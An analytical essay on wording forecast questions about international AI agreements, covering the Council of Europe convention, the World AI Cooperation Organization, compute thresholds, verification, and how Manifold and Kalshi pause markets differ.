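
### Questions about a "first" or "any" treaty

A forecast question can go wrong if it assumes that no AI treaty exists when one already does. The Council of Europe's convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe's Framework Convention* lists ten signatories from that day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU.

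Suppose a question opened in 2023 and asked whether countries would sign "any legally binding AI treaty" by 2030. It should have resolved YES in September 2024, when the first countries signed the convention, more than five years before the question's deadline. If the question's author had been hoping for restraint on frontier models, this was a false YES. Forecasters who had given the question a 30% chance would then look too pessimistic about AI diplomacy, even if they had been right about the kind of treaty the author cared about.

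If the same question opened in 2025, its condition was already true at the start. Forecasters would suspect that the author wanted something new, and they would have to guess whether the resolver agreed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they see a 60% chance that the resolver will count the existing convention, and a 10% chance of a new treaty by the deadline. The forecast should then be

0.6 + (0.4 × 0.1) = 64%.

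Sixty of those 64 points measure uncertainty about the resolver. Someone who saw only the title would think that a new treaty was likely.

The Manifold question on an AI treaty in 2026 requires three countries to sign a binding text. The Council of Europe's convention had 18 signatories when 2026 began, and exactly three countries have signed it since then: Armenia in January, North Macedonia in May and Albania in June. A trader could therefore defend the claim that three countries signed a legally binding AI treaty in 2026. The creator almost certainly had a new treaty in mind, so NO would be the sensible outcome if nothing else happened, but the creator's clarification left open whether the treaty had to be new.

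The word "first" causes a different problem when a question asks for a date. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, and signing began that September. The first ratification came in May 2026, and the first by a state came that October. The convention cannot now enter into force before April 2027, although an update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) announced its entry into force prematurely. The question "When will the first binding AI treaty be concluded?" could therefore have answers almost three years apart, all based on the same treaty.

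A question writer who wants a new agreement can require that the text "opened for signature after this question opened". For a treaty between two countries that never opens for signature, "signed for the first time" would work better. Both wordings stop later signatures and ratifications of an old treaty from counting. Excluding the convention by name is clearer to readers, but it doesn't rule out other old treaties the writer has forgotten.

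The criteria should say whether later additions to the convention count. The preamble says that "further instruments" may supplement it on specific issues. If governments added a protocol with binding rules on frontier models, it would normally be a separate treaty that states sign and ratify. A question that excluded "the Council of Europe convention and anything adopted under it" would then wrongly resolve NO despite those rules, so the exclusion should cover only the 2024 text.

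## Which states have to join

The United States and China have each signed an AI treaty that the other has not. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention, and China signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Whether either treaty is enough for a forecast question depends on the question's participation criteria, which can name the states that must join, set a minimum number of members, or require members to hold a minimum share of something relevant, such as the world's AI computing power.

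### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the organization as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

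Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. The last to join may be Kyrgyzstan, whose head of government announced in September that it had become a founding member, Radio Free Europe's Kyrgyz service reported.

The United States and Canada did not join. Xinhua reported that the first 29 signatories were all from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, and neither country is among the later signatories. None of the members named in these reports belongs to the G7 or the EU, and reporters would very likely have mentioned Japan or Germany if either had joined.

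The agreement's stated aims include making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but most of the organization's priorities are about spreading the technology. Xinhua lists them as training, joint research and technical cooperation for developing countries; matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it; and supporting the UN's role in governance. Xinhua also says that membership will not place "unnecessary" limits on any country's AI development.

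The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved the agreement on 6 November, in a one-sentence decision published by Xinhua. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first member to do so, according to Yicai. Russia's government issued a decree "accepting" the agreement on 18 November and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti. That instruction suggests China is the depositary.

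Both governments had signed in July, so the later steps are good evidence that the agreement requires ratification or an equivalent. But both steps are domestic decisions, and the Chinese decision doesn't mention a deposit. If a question had asked on 30 November how many states had ratified, a resolver could have defended an answer of zero, one or two.

Xinhua's summary of the agreement covers its principles, structure, decision procedures and membership, but not how many ratifications it needs to enter into force. The nearest precedent is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also proposed and hosts and the United States also declined to join. Its founding treaty needed ratification by ten signatories holding at least half of the initial capital, and it took effect in December 2015, just under six months after the signing. With a similar threshold, WAICO could come into existence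 early in 2027, though one precedent is weak evidence. Until the agreement takes effect, WAICO's "founding members" have signed it but are not parties to it.

### Naming the states

Most questions that name states require the United States and China to join, because nearly all the companies that train the most capable models are based in one of the two. WAICO does not meet this requirement, which is the right result for anyone who wants to know whether the two countries will restrain each other.

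An agreement can pass this test and still not cover the activity it was meant to limit. If the two governments capped training runs only on their own territory, their companies could move the largest runs to rented data centres in the Gulf, where the treaty would not apply.

Requiring China to join can also exclude agreements that matter. In January 2023 Japan and the Netherlands agreed with the United States to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China, which would never have joined an agreement aimed at it. The three governments published no joint text, but the Japanese and Dutch rules that followed have limited which chips Chinese companies can make.

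### Counting the states

A minimum number of states is the easiest participation test to check, but it gives every state the same weight. A treaty could include 191 of the UN's 193 member states and still leave out the United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are based. WAICO includes China but not the United States, so its agreement would not bind the home government of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta even if it did limit training. That agreement would meet any threshold up to 38 signatures, while a limit agreed by the United States and China alone would fail a threshold of three.

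Manifold's question on an AI treaty in 2026, which requires at least three countries, has this problem. WAICO's founding agreement appears to meet all the creator's conditions, and Stan (2026) called it a treaty in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. The market should resolve YES unless the creator takes "legally binding" to mean already in force. Traders who took the creator's example, the Montreal Protocol, as a guide to what the treaty must contain would have good reason to feel misled by a YES.

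Counting ratifications works better when many states contribute to a problem. The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life beyond national waters, needed 60 ratifications. It reached that number on 19 September 2025 and entered into force 120 days later, according to High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*. But a ratification may not cover all of a state's territory. Denmark's, for example, doesn't apply to Greenland or the Faroe Islands. If an AI treaty allowed the same exclusion, a state's ratification could count toward the total even if its largest data centres were outside the rules.

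A question can also require a minimum number of states from a named group. One Metaculus question, listed beside RyanBeck's *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies* (2023), asks whether a new international organization focused on AI safety will exist before 2029 with at least three G7 countries taking part. In October 2025, the forecast was 40%. WAICO would not qualify with its present members, but Canada, Italy and Japan could make the question resolve YES by founding a small research institute without the United States or China.

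### Requiring a share

Some environmental treaties take effect only when the states that have joined account for a large enough share of the problem. The Paris Agreement required states with at least 55% of global emissions, and the Montreal Protocol required states with at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

A forecast question could apply the same idea to computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the capacity of the AI supercomputers it knew of, and China about 15%. On those figures, a treaty between the United States and Iceland would meet a 50% threshold. A treaty in which China, the EU, India and Japan required safety tests before any model could enter their markets would fall short, although American developers would probably care a great deal about losing those customers.

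A writer who wants to require both the United States and China would do better to name them than to raise the threshold. A state with a share of *s* per cent is indispensable only when the threshold is above 100 − *s* per cent, so the United States is indispensable at any threshold above 25%, but China only above 85%.

High thresholds can also give one state a veto. The Kyoto Protocol could not enter into force until industrialised countries accounting for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions ratified it. After the United States, with about 36%, refused to ratify, the other countries could reach only 47% without Russia's 17%. The protocol entered into force in February 2005, three months after Russia ratified.

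Kyoto's negotiators could attach a table of emissions to the treaty, but nobody keeps an official record of AI computing power, and Epoch AI estimated that its data covered only 10–20% of the total. The criteria would have to name a dataset and a date. They would also have to say whether chips count for the country where they are installed or the one where their owner is based. An American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi would count for the United Arab Emirates under the first rule and for the United States under the second.

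The next table applies one version of each test to five agreements. A state counts as joining if it signed the agreement or, for informal deals, agreed to the terms. The table uses Epoch AI's 2025 shares.

| Agreement | Both the US and China | At least 20 states | At least half of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO's founding agreement | No | Yes | No |
| Council of Europe convention | No | Yes, with exactly 20 besides the EU | Yes |
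| Chip equipment deal of 2023 | No | No | Yes |
| Invented US–China cap on training | Yes | No | Yes |
| New Delhi summit declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the New Delhi declaration passes all three tests, but it contains no concrete commitments, so a participation test is useful only alongside a requirement about content.

### What makes an agreement "international"

Some instruments apply across borders but are not agreements between states. If a question's only criteria are "international" and "binding", the resolver has little basis for deciding whether they count.

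The most important example is the EU's AI Act, which is binding law in 27 countries, with fines for companies that break it, and reaches foreign developers who sell in the EU. News reports sometimes have to distinguish it from the Council of Europe's convention, as Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence* did. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, whereas the Act is legislation, and EU governments can adopt a regulation by majority vote that also binds those that voted against it. The member states did consent to the treaties that give the EU this power, but those treaties are not about AI, so the Act should not count as an "agreement". But it would be hard to exclude from a question about "binding international rules on AI", and a reader who wants to know whether developers face enforceable duties in many countries would probably want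 it included.

A binding UN Security Council resolution could go further, because it would apply to every member state. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required every state to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and no government had to sign or ratify it. The Council could in principle order all states to stop private companies from training certain models. Such a resolution would need nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France, so the United States and China would both have to support it or abstain.

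A question that required the two countries to be "party to a treaty" would still resolve NO. If the author cares about obligations, the criteria should accept a resolution that binds both countries. The resolver would then have to check the verbs, because the Council normally uses "decides" for provisions it intends to be binding and "calls upon" or "urges" for those it does not.

Companies can reach an agreement that covers the leading developers without any state taking part. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, made a voluntary promise to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. A stricter agreement could be an enforceable contract, but it would be binding under some country's national law, and competition authorities might object if rivals agreed to limit what they build. Company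 agreements belong in a separate question about industry commitments, because they would score zero on a test that counts states, however many developers joined.

In October 2026 the Council of Europe and Microsoft signed an agreement on promoting human rights, democracy and the rule of law as AI advances. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as a framework for cooperation, so it is easy to confuse with the Framework Convention in a quick search. But the agreement is not a treaty, even if it contains binding duties, because one party is a company.

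In 1952, the International Court of Justice rejected Britain's argument that an oil concession between Iran and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was also an agreement between the British and Iranian governments. The court treated it as a contract between a government and a foreign company. A question writer can exclude such deals by requiring an agreement "between states or international organizations".

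### Can an agreement matter without both?

Many people would say that the United States and China must both join, because neither will accept a burdensome limit that doesn't bind the other. An agreement without either country would have little effect on the most capable systems, and if only one joined, its developers might fall behind the other's. WAICO is consistent with this view, since its members include China but not the United States and it promises not to impose "unnecessary" limits. But it is weak evidence, because China designed it for cooperation and never presented it as a way to slow anyone down.

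A smaller group can constrain outsiders if it controls something they need. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975 with seven states and has never had a binding treaty. From 1992 its members required buyers of most nuclear exports to open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection. India, a non-member, could buy little until 2008, when the group exempted it in return for inspections of its civilian reactors. But India kept its nuclear weapons, and Pakistan built nuclear weapons with technology its agents had obtained despite export controls.

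An AI supplier group would in some ways be in a stronger position, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. The group would need Taiwan's cooperation, but most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state. A question that counted only states might therefore leave out one of the most important participants.

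The reply's weakness is that suppliers restrain only their customers. The 2023 equipment deal made it harder for Chinese companies to obtain advanced chips, but did not limit what American companies could train with theirs. A group that included the United States could hold back China, but it would restrain the leading American developers only if Washington chose to. To restrain them without the United States, a group would have to deny chips or equipment to its most powerful ally, which is hard to imagine at present.

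Access to markets can also push states to join. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, and nearly every country eventually joined. Trade pressure may not have been enough by itself, because China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. Coalitions can also share members with competing coalitions or lose members to them. Kazakhstan, a founding member of WAICO, joined the AI Opportunity Partnership in Washington three weeks before the Shanghai signing, as Казахстанская правда's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026) reported.

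Mutual restraint requires both the United States and China, but an agreement without one of them can still matter. The United States would be harder to replace. A coalition it led could slow Chinese developers by restricting their access to chips, while China has no comparable leverage over American developers.

A policymaker who wants to know whether a rival will accept limits should name both states in the question and require both to join. A researcher who wants to know whether the leading developers will face limits could instead require that the obligations apply to developers based in both countries, either because their governments joined or because other states made access to chips or markets conditional on compliance. Establishing this would take a resolver much longer than looking up two names on a list of parties.

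## Whether the agreement must cover frontier models or limit development

An agreement that both the United States and China have joined can still cover the wrong AI, or require almost nothing of them. The word "substantive" is ambiguous here, because some people use it for an agreement that covers the AI they are worried about, and others for one with demanding rules. A treaty banning weapons that choose their own targets would be demanding, but it might have nothing to do with frontier models, since software small enough to run on a drone can recognise a vehicle. The Paris Call is about the most capable models in the world, but most of its promises are too vague to break.

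### Defining frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. Inspectors would find that definition very hard to apply, so drafters replace it with a measure that is easier to establish, usually the amount of computation ("compute") used in training. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Scholefield and colleagues, who reviewed proposals for AI agreements, give two reasons for using this measure. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and outsiders can detect and measure compute on this scale because it depends on chips from a concentrated supply chain.

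The thresholds in existing proposals and laws differ by a factor of 100,000. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The last column of the table shows whether each threshold would cover a new model on that scale.

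| Threshold (FLOP) | Source | Rule above the threshold | Covers a new DeepSeek-R1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Treaty proposed by Miotti and Wasil | A global cap, reviewed at least once a year | Yes |
| 10²² | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring | Yes |
| 10²³ | TAISC proposal | Only a joint international laboratory may train | Yes |
| 10²⁴ | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Ban | Yes |
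| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" | No |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | TAISC proposal | Ban | No |
| 10²⁶ | US executive order of 2023, since revoked | Reporting to the government | No |

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. First, better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP when governments sign a treaty would need only about 4 × 10²³ three years later, and could fall below a 10²⁵ threshold. Second, developers spend more on each training run, so the threshold starts to cover models that are no longer exceptional. GPT-4 was one of very few models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, but Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by mid-2025.

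Most proposals therefore allow the threshold to be revised, and some researchers think this should happen every couple of months. A forecast question that specifies a threshold, such as "a ban on training above 10²⁵ FLOP", could resolve NO because the negotiators chose a different one.

Developers could also exploit the counting rules. Researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count only the first stage of training, or also later training and the compute a model uses while answering. A company could train a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the first stage and then use the same amount for reinforcement learning. The total would be 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the model would stay below a 10²⁵ threshold if the treaty counted only the first stage.

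Definitions based on capability avoid the counting problem. The campaign group PauseAI has proposed including models that developers expect to exceed GPT-4. That described the frontier in 2023, but small models now outperform GPT-4, so the same words would cover nearly every new general-purpose model. A comparison with the best current model would stay up to date, but it would miss a dangerous model that only matched last year's leader. Capabilities are also hard to predict before training, when a regulator would have to decide whether to allow a run. Scholefield and colleagues note that even after training, changes to the prompts can significantly alter a model's test results. A developer could therefore stay below a capability threshold by testing its model badly.

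A list of named developers is the easiest definition to apply, but it becomes outdated as soon as a new company catches up, and a listed company could move its largest projects into a new subsidiary. Treaties bind states, so they are unlikely to name companies, but forecast questions sometimes do.

Question writers can avoid guessing which definition negotiators will choose by testing the treaty against real models. For example, the criteria could require that it "would apply to new training on the scale of the three most capable models released in the year before signing". A treaty could meet this condition with a threshold in FLOP, a capability test or a licensing system. The condition can be hard to check, because many developers don't publish their training compute, and Scher and colleagues had confident estimates for only some well-known models.

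### A treaty on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and they held a review conference in Geneva that began on 16 November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Halfway through, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

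But the conference worked by consensus, so any one state could block a decision. On the last night, the majority gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States. The planned "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and then just "an instrument". Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" this instrument and include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both were gone.

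States finally decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Løvold, who favours a treaty, presents the outcome as a failure, but the Japanese report also says that states did not agree to start negotiating a protocol.

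A question on whether treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons would begin in 2026 should therefore resolve NO, unless talks start elsewhere before the year ends. The majority removed the reference to negotiation because Russia would not accept it, and nobody has yet decided that the text being drafted will bind anyone. Someone could still argue that drafting a text which may become a protocol amounts to negotiation.

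If the experts produce a binding protocol in 2028, it would clearly be a treaty on AI, but it might not prohibit anything new. One draft sentence at the conference would have had the protocol mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law. If the protocol prohibited nothing new, a question about any binding AI treaty would resolve YES, but a question about a treaty that *prohibits* autonomous weapons, like the one on Metaculus, would resolve NO.

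Whether the protocol limited development would depend on which activities it banned. The convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans the use and transfer of these weapons, but not their development. An AI protocol that followed this example would restrict use without limiting development. If it also banned development, it would forbid building certain AI systems and so count as a limit on development, but it wouldn't restrict any general-purpose model. A written version of the Shenzhen understanding on human control of military decisions would be just as narrow. Questions about frontier models should exclude agreements that apply only to weapons, and questions about "AI treaties" in general should specify whether such agreements count.

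Tying a question on autonomous weapons to this one convention would also be a mistake. After its members agreed to only weak rules on landmines in 1996, a group of states left the forum and completed a separate treaty banning landmines the next year. Løvold expects supporters of rules on autonomous weapons to turn to another forum too.

### From talking to inspection

The obligations in an AI agreement can range from holding a meeting to shutting down a data centre. The table lists them roughly in order of how demanding they are.

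| Obligation | What states must do | Real instrument or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | Send officials to meetings | US–China dialogue announced in September 2026 |
| Sharing information | Report incidents or test results to others | US–China channel for AI incidents |
| Creating a body | Found an organisation and pay for it | World AI Cooperation Organization |
| Reporting and testing | Make developers test models and disclose the results | Testing requested in the Call for Control of September 2026 |
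| Conditional permission to train | Stop developers from continuing unless they meet safety conditions | Conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues |
| Caps or bans | Forbid some training outright | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues |
| Inspection and penalties | Let others check compliance, and punish breaches | Chip monitoring and sanctions in the same draft |

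Governments have already announced or signed agreements to talk, share information and create a body. The entries from mandatory testing onward are only proposals. The closest signed treaty is the Council of Europe convention, which requires testing systems "where appropriate" but only requires governments to consider a moratorium.

The weakest rule that counts as a limit on development is one that makes permission to train conditional. Mandatory testing before release is weaker, because a developer can still build any model and let its own staff use it. Even if everyone followed the Call for Control, developers could keep training larger models.

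Inspection is last in the table because governments resist it most, but it can accompany a mild obligation. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian reactors that no treaty forbids. The Biological Weapons Convention also shows that a ban can exist without inspections. Criteria should therefore treat what states must do and how others can check it as separate requirements.

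Canada's proposal for a Technology Stability Board could involve several different obligations. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with G7 counterparts on 22 September 2026 and said the board would evaluate models before their release (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Uuk reports that several European groups have asked EU leaders to support the proposal. The board was still only a proposal on 3 December, when Solomon said governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

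If governments only founded the board and hired staff, they would have created a body. If they also required their developers to submit models, they would have agreed to mandatory testing. They could go further and let the board block a release, but that would still restrict deployment rather than development.

Prime Minister Mark Carney has compared Canada's proposed board to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created in 2009 to watch for risks to the world's financial system. The Financial Stability Board works without a treaty. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations, and members decide whether to put its recommendations into national rules. If Canada's board followed this example, a question that required a treaty would resolve NO even if every leading developer submitted its models voluntarily. American participation is also doubtful. The Canadian Press'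 *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) noted that in September the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI.

Companies may create their own AI safety body before states do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch an AI safety standards organisation by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A question that asked only for "a new international AI safety body" could resolve YES because of this organisation, even though no state would have accepted any obligation.

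### Three proposals for limits

The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025 would require developers above a compute threshold to accept audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits. The treaty would not ban any training at the start, but the network could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

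For a forecast question, the important feature of this plan is that it gives the institutes a legal power to stop training, which they might never use. A question that required "a halt" would resolve NO on the day the treaty took effect, and might still do so years later, even though every leading developer would need to keep the institutes satisfied. Question writers could count such a treaty by accepting "a body with authority to halt training", whether or not that body has ever halted any.

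How much this power restrains developers would depend on who bears the burden of proof. The review describes a dispute between researchers who assume that policymakers must show a model is dangerous and others who want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Inconclusive tests would let training continue under the first rule but stop it under the second. Tests would often be inconclusive, since nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. A strict question could therefore require the agreement to forbid training above the threshold until the developer has shown that it is safe.

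In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, proposed a much stricter draft agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would remain unrestricted, and people could keep using existing models. The coalition would also restrict research that would advance progress toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

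The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track the production of new ones and check what their owners use them for. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the 10²² threshold, but about four years to reach 10²⁴. So a hidden group of chips within the limit could complete a run that requires approval without getting it, but one group alone would take too long to get near the ban. An owner might try to combine several groups, which is one reason the draft also relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections.

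Two of these provisions could improve a forecast criterion. The research restrictions would slow the gains from better algorithms, which a compute cap does not affect. The limit on unmonitored chips gives a resolver something definite to look for in a text. But a question that required all these provisions would be about one particular plan. The proposal concedes that the political will for it does not exist, and it describes a staged version that would build up to the full agreement, but the early stages would not meet a criterion based on the final one.

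In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Finke assumes a compute cap is in place and asks how it should end. He surveys earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, naval forces and the environment. None set out conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover a single state that wants to leave.

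Finke recommends keeping the limits for a fixed period. A new organisation, founded at the start, would specify the conditions for relaxing them afterwards. States could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which an outsider buys enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. Finke acknowledges that faster construction would undermine this reasoning.

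Exit terms matter for forecasts because a cap can lose its effect in ways that may not change how a question resolves. Finke envisages raising the limit in steps, and a sufficiently high limit is equivalent to none. If a treaty capped training at 10³⁰ FLOP, far above any known run, a question on whether "a cap on training is in force" would resolve YES even though the cap would not constrain any developer. The criteria should require a cap below the largest known training run at the time of signing.

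They should also set a minimum duration, perhaps one year, so that a halt of a few weeks doesn't count. Excluding treaties that allow withdrawal would be unwise, because most arms control treaties allow it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, lets a party leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal on those grounds, and the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. A question that requires the treaty to be in force for a named state on some later date should include a rule for disputed withdrawals.

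### Two markets on a halt

Manifold's market on a moratorium and a contract on the US exchange Kalshi both concern a stop to AI development, but they require very different events. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* contains the contract's full terms.

| Clause | Manifold moratorium market | Kalshi pause contract |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a halt | A pause or ban on training beyond a capability threshold, or strict limits meant to prevent AGI | A pause in developing or training any model, or in "any other AI research" |
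| Which AI | Frontier systems; a ban on weapons alone does not count | Any |
| Who must act | The US, China, the EU and the UK, or a coalition that commits itself to coercing outsiders | Any one of xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind |
| Enforcement | Real mechanisms, such as licensing, chip controls, inspections or sanctions | None |
| Reason | The policy must explicitly aim at such a halt or limit | "For safety reasons" |
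| Minimum duration | None | None |
| Deadline | Before 1 January 2034 | A date that Kalshi sets for each version |

The Manifold rules set strict requirements for substance but loose ones for legal form. A "coordinated set of national policies" is enough, so governments wouldn't need to sign anything. The restriction has to be "binding or enforced", so a non-binding deal would count if each government enforced it at home. The rules list enforcement mechanisms only as examples, so national licensing might qualify even if no country could inspect another.

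The market's wording is inconsistent about deployment, which could cause a dispute. The introduction defines a moratorium as a halt to "training or deploying" frontier systems, but the clause on substance refers only to training and to strict limits intended to prevent AGI. If the four powers banned the release of new frontier models but let developers keep training them, the introduction would support a YES and the clause on substance would support a NO.

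The clause on participants could exclude a treaty that deserved to count. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed the cap. The signatories would then include the United States, the United Kingdom and most EU members, but not the EU itself or members outside NATO, such as Ireland and Austria, so the rule naming the EU would not be met if read literally. The signatories could still qualify as a coercive coalition, but only if they both put diplomatic pressure on outsiders and made credible statements about escalation. The draft by Scher and colleagues would fit the coalition clause better, since it provides for sanctions and for disrupting dangerous projects if necessary.

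Kalshi's contract is far easier to satisfy. If Anthropic stopped work on one small experimental model for a week because of a worrying test result, and announced the pause, the contract should pay out, even if Anthropic kept training its largest model throughout. But a pause by Meta, DeepSeek or any other unlisted company would not count, even one that lasted for years.

The phrase "for safety reasons" is the only demanding part, and whether it is met depends heavily on what companies choose to announce. A developer that shelved a project because it was too expensive might cite safety instead. Another might say nothing after stopping a model because it was dangerous, and the contract would then miss the kind of event its title describes unless *The New York Times*, the only other source the rules allow, reported it.

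If the two had the same deadline, almost anything that made the Manifold market resolve YES would also satisfy Kalshi's contract, because a government ban on frontier training would force at least one of the four companies to stop something. If a company stopped only because the law required it, though, its reason might be open to dispute. Kalshi's contract could also resolve YES when the Manifold market didn't, so its price should be higher, perhaps much higher. The Manifold market stood at 23% in March 2026. A reader who took a Kalshi price as the chance of an international moratorium would be badly misled.

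### Should a criterion require limits?

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI have a good reason to count only agreements that limit development. They fear what a sufficiently capable model might do, even before its release, and reporting rules still allow developers to build one. Without this requirement, weak agreements can count. For example, the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement may qualify under Manifold's 2026 question.

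The usual objection to a high bar is that it hides real early steps. The ozone treaties are a strong example. In March 1985, governments adopted a convention that mainly obliged them to cooperate on research and exchange information about the ozone layer, but it set no limits on any chemical. Two and a half years later they signed the Montreal Protocol, which did set limits. The convention would not have counted under a 1985 forecasting question that accepted only binding limits, even though it set up the process that led to them.

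Supporters of a high bar can point to the 1992 UN climate convention, which also began with reporting and general promises. Global emissions are much higher today than they were then. A weak first agreement can thus precede either real limits or decades of slow progress, and people at the time had no reliable way to tell which would follow. The objection may be a good reason to forecast early agreements, but it doesn't establish that they should count as limits.

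Another objection is that limits may do little to slow development. Finke points out that a cap on training compute will not by itself pause AI progress. This is a reason not to infer too much from a YES, but a weak reason to drop the requirement, because a cap would still remove one of the main ways developers make models more capable.

Requiring an outright ban would be too strict. Under the conditional treaty, the institutes could refuse to let a dangerous project continue, which might stop it just as effectively. A requirement that developers get permission before or during training should therefore count if somebody has the legal power to refuse it, but registration with automatic approval should not.

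### Should it require verification?

Governments have reason to distrust each other's promises on AI, since a country that secretly continued training could gain a large advantage. Scher and colleagues make verification central for that reason. Verification is already a problem within the EU. According to Uuk, the groups that wrote to EU leaders complained that the AI Act's strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. If a regulator with legal powers over companies in its market has to rely on their word, foreign governments would find it even harder to check their claims.

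Yet a criterion requiring inspections would have excluded some of the most important arms control agreements of the Cold War. The 1963 ban on most nuclear tests had no inspections, and neither did the two US–Soviet agreements of 1972. Under the 1972 agreements, each side counted the other's missile launchers mainly by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Each country could detect a large violation without entering the other's territory.

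AI training is harder to verify from a distance. A satellite can find a large data centre, and its power consumption roughly indicates how many chips are running, but neither shows whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring devices. The success of satellites in the 1970s is therefore only weak evidence that an AI cap can be trusted without inspections.

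A reasonable compromise is to require some way of checking compliance that does not depend entirely on developers' statements, such as inspections, chips that report their use, or audits by an international body. The criteria should not require a particular technology, because a workable treaty might use one that doesn't exist yet. They probably shouldn't require specified penalties either. Finke observes that breaches of an ordinary treaty may lead to sanctions or a complaint to the UN Security Council, and that without stronger tools the main reason to comply would be reputation.

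For someone who wants to know whether the leading developers will face real limits, the criteria could be worded as follows:

> The agreement must ban or cap new training on the scale of the three most capable models released in the year before signing, or require permission for it that can be refused. These limits must apply for at least one year. The agreement must also give other parties or an international body a way to check compliance without relying only on developers' statements.

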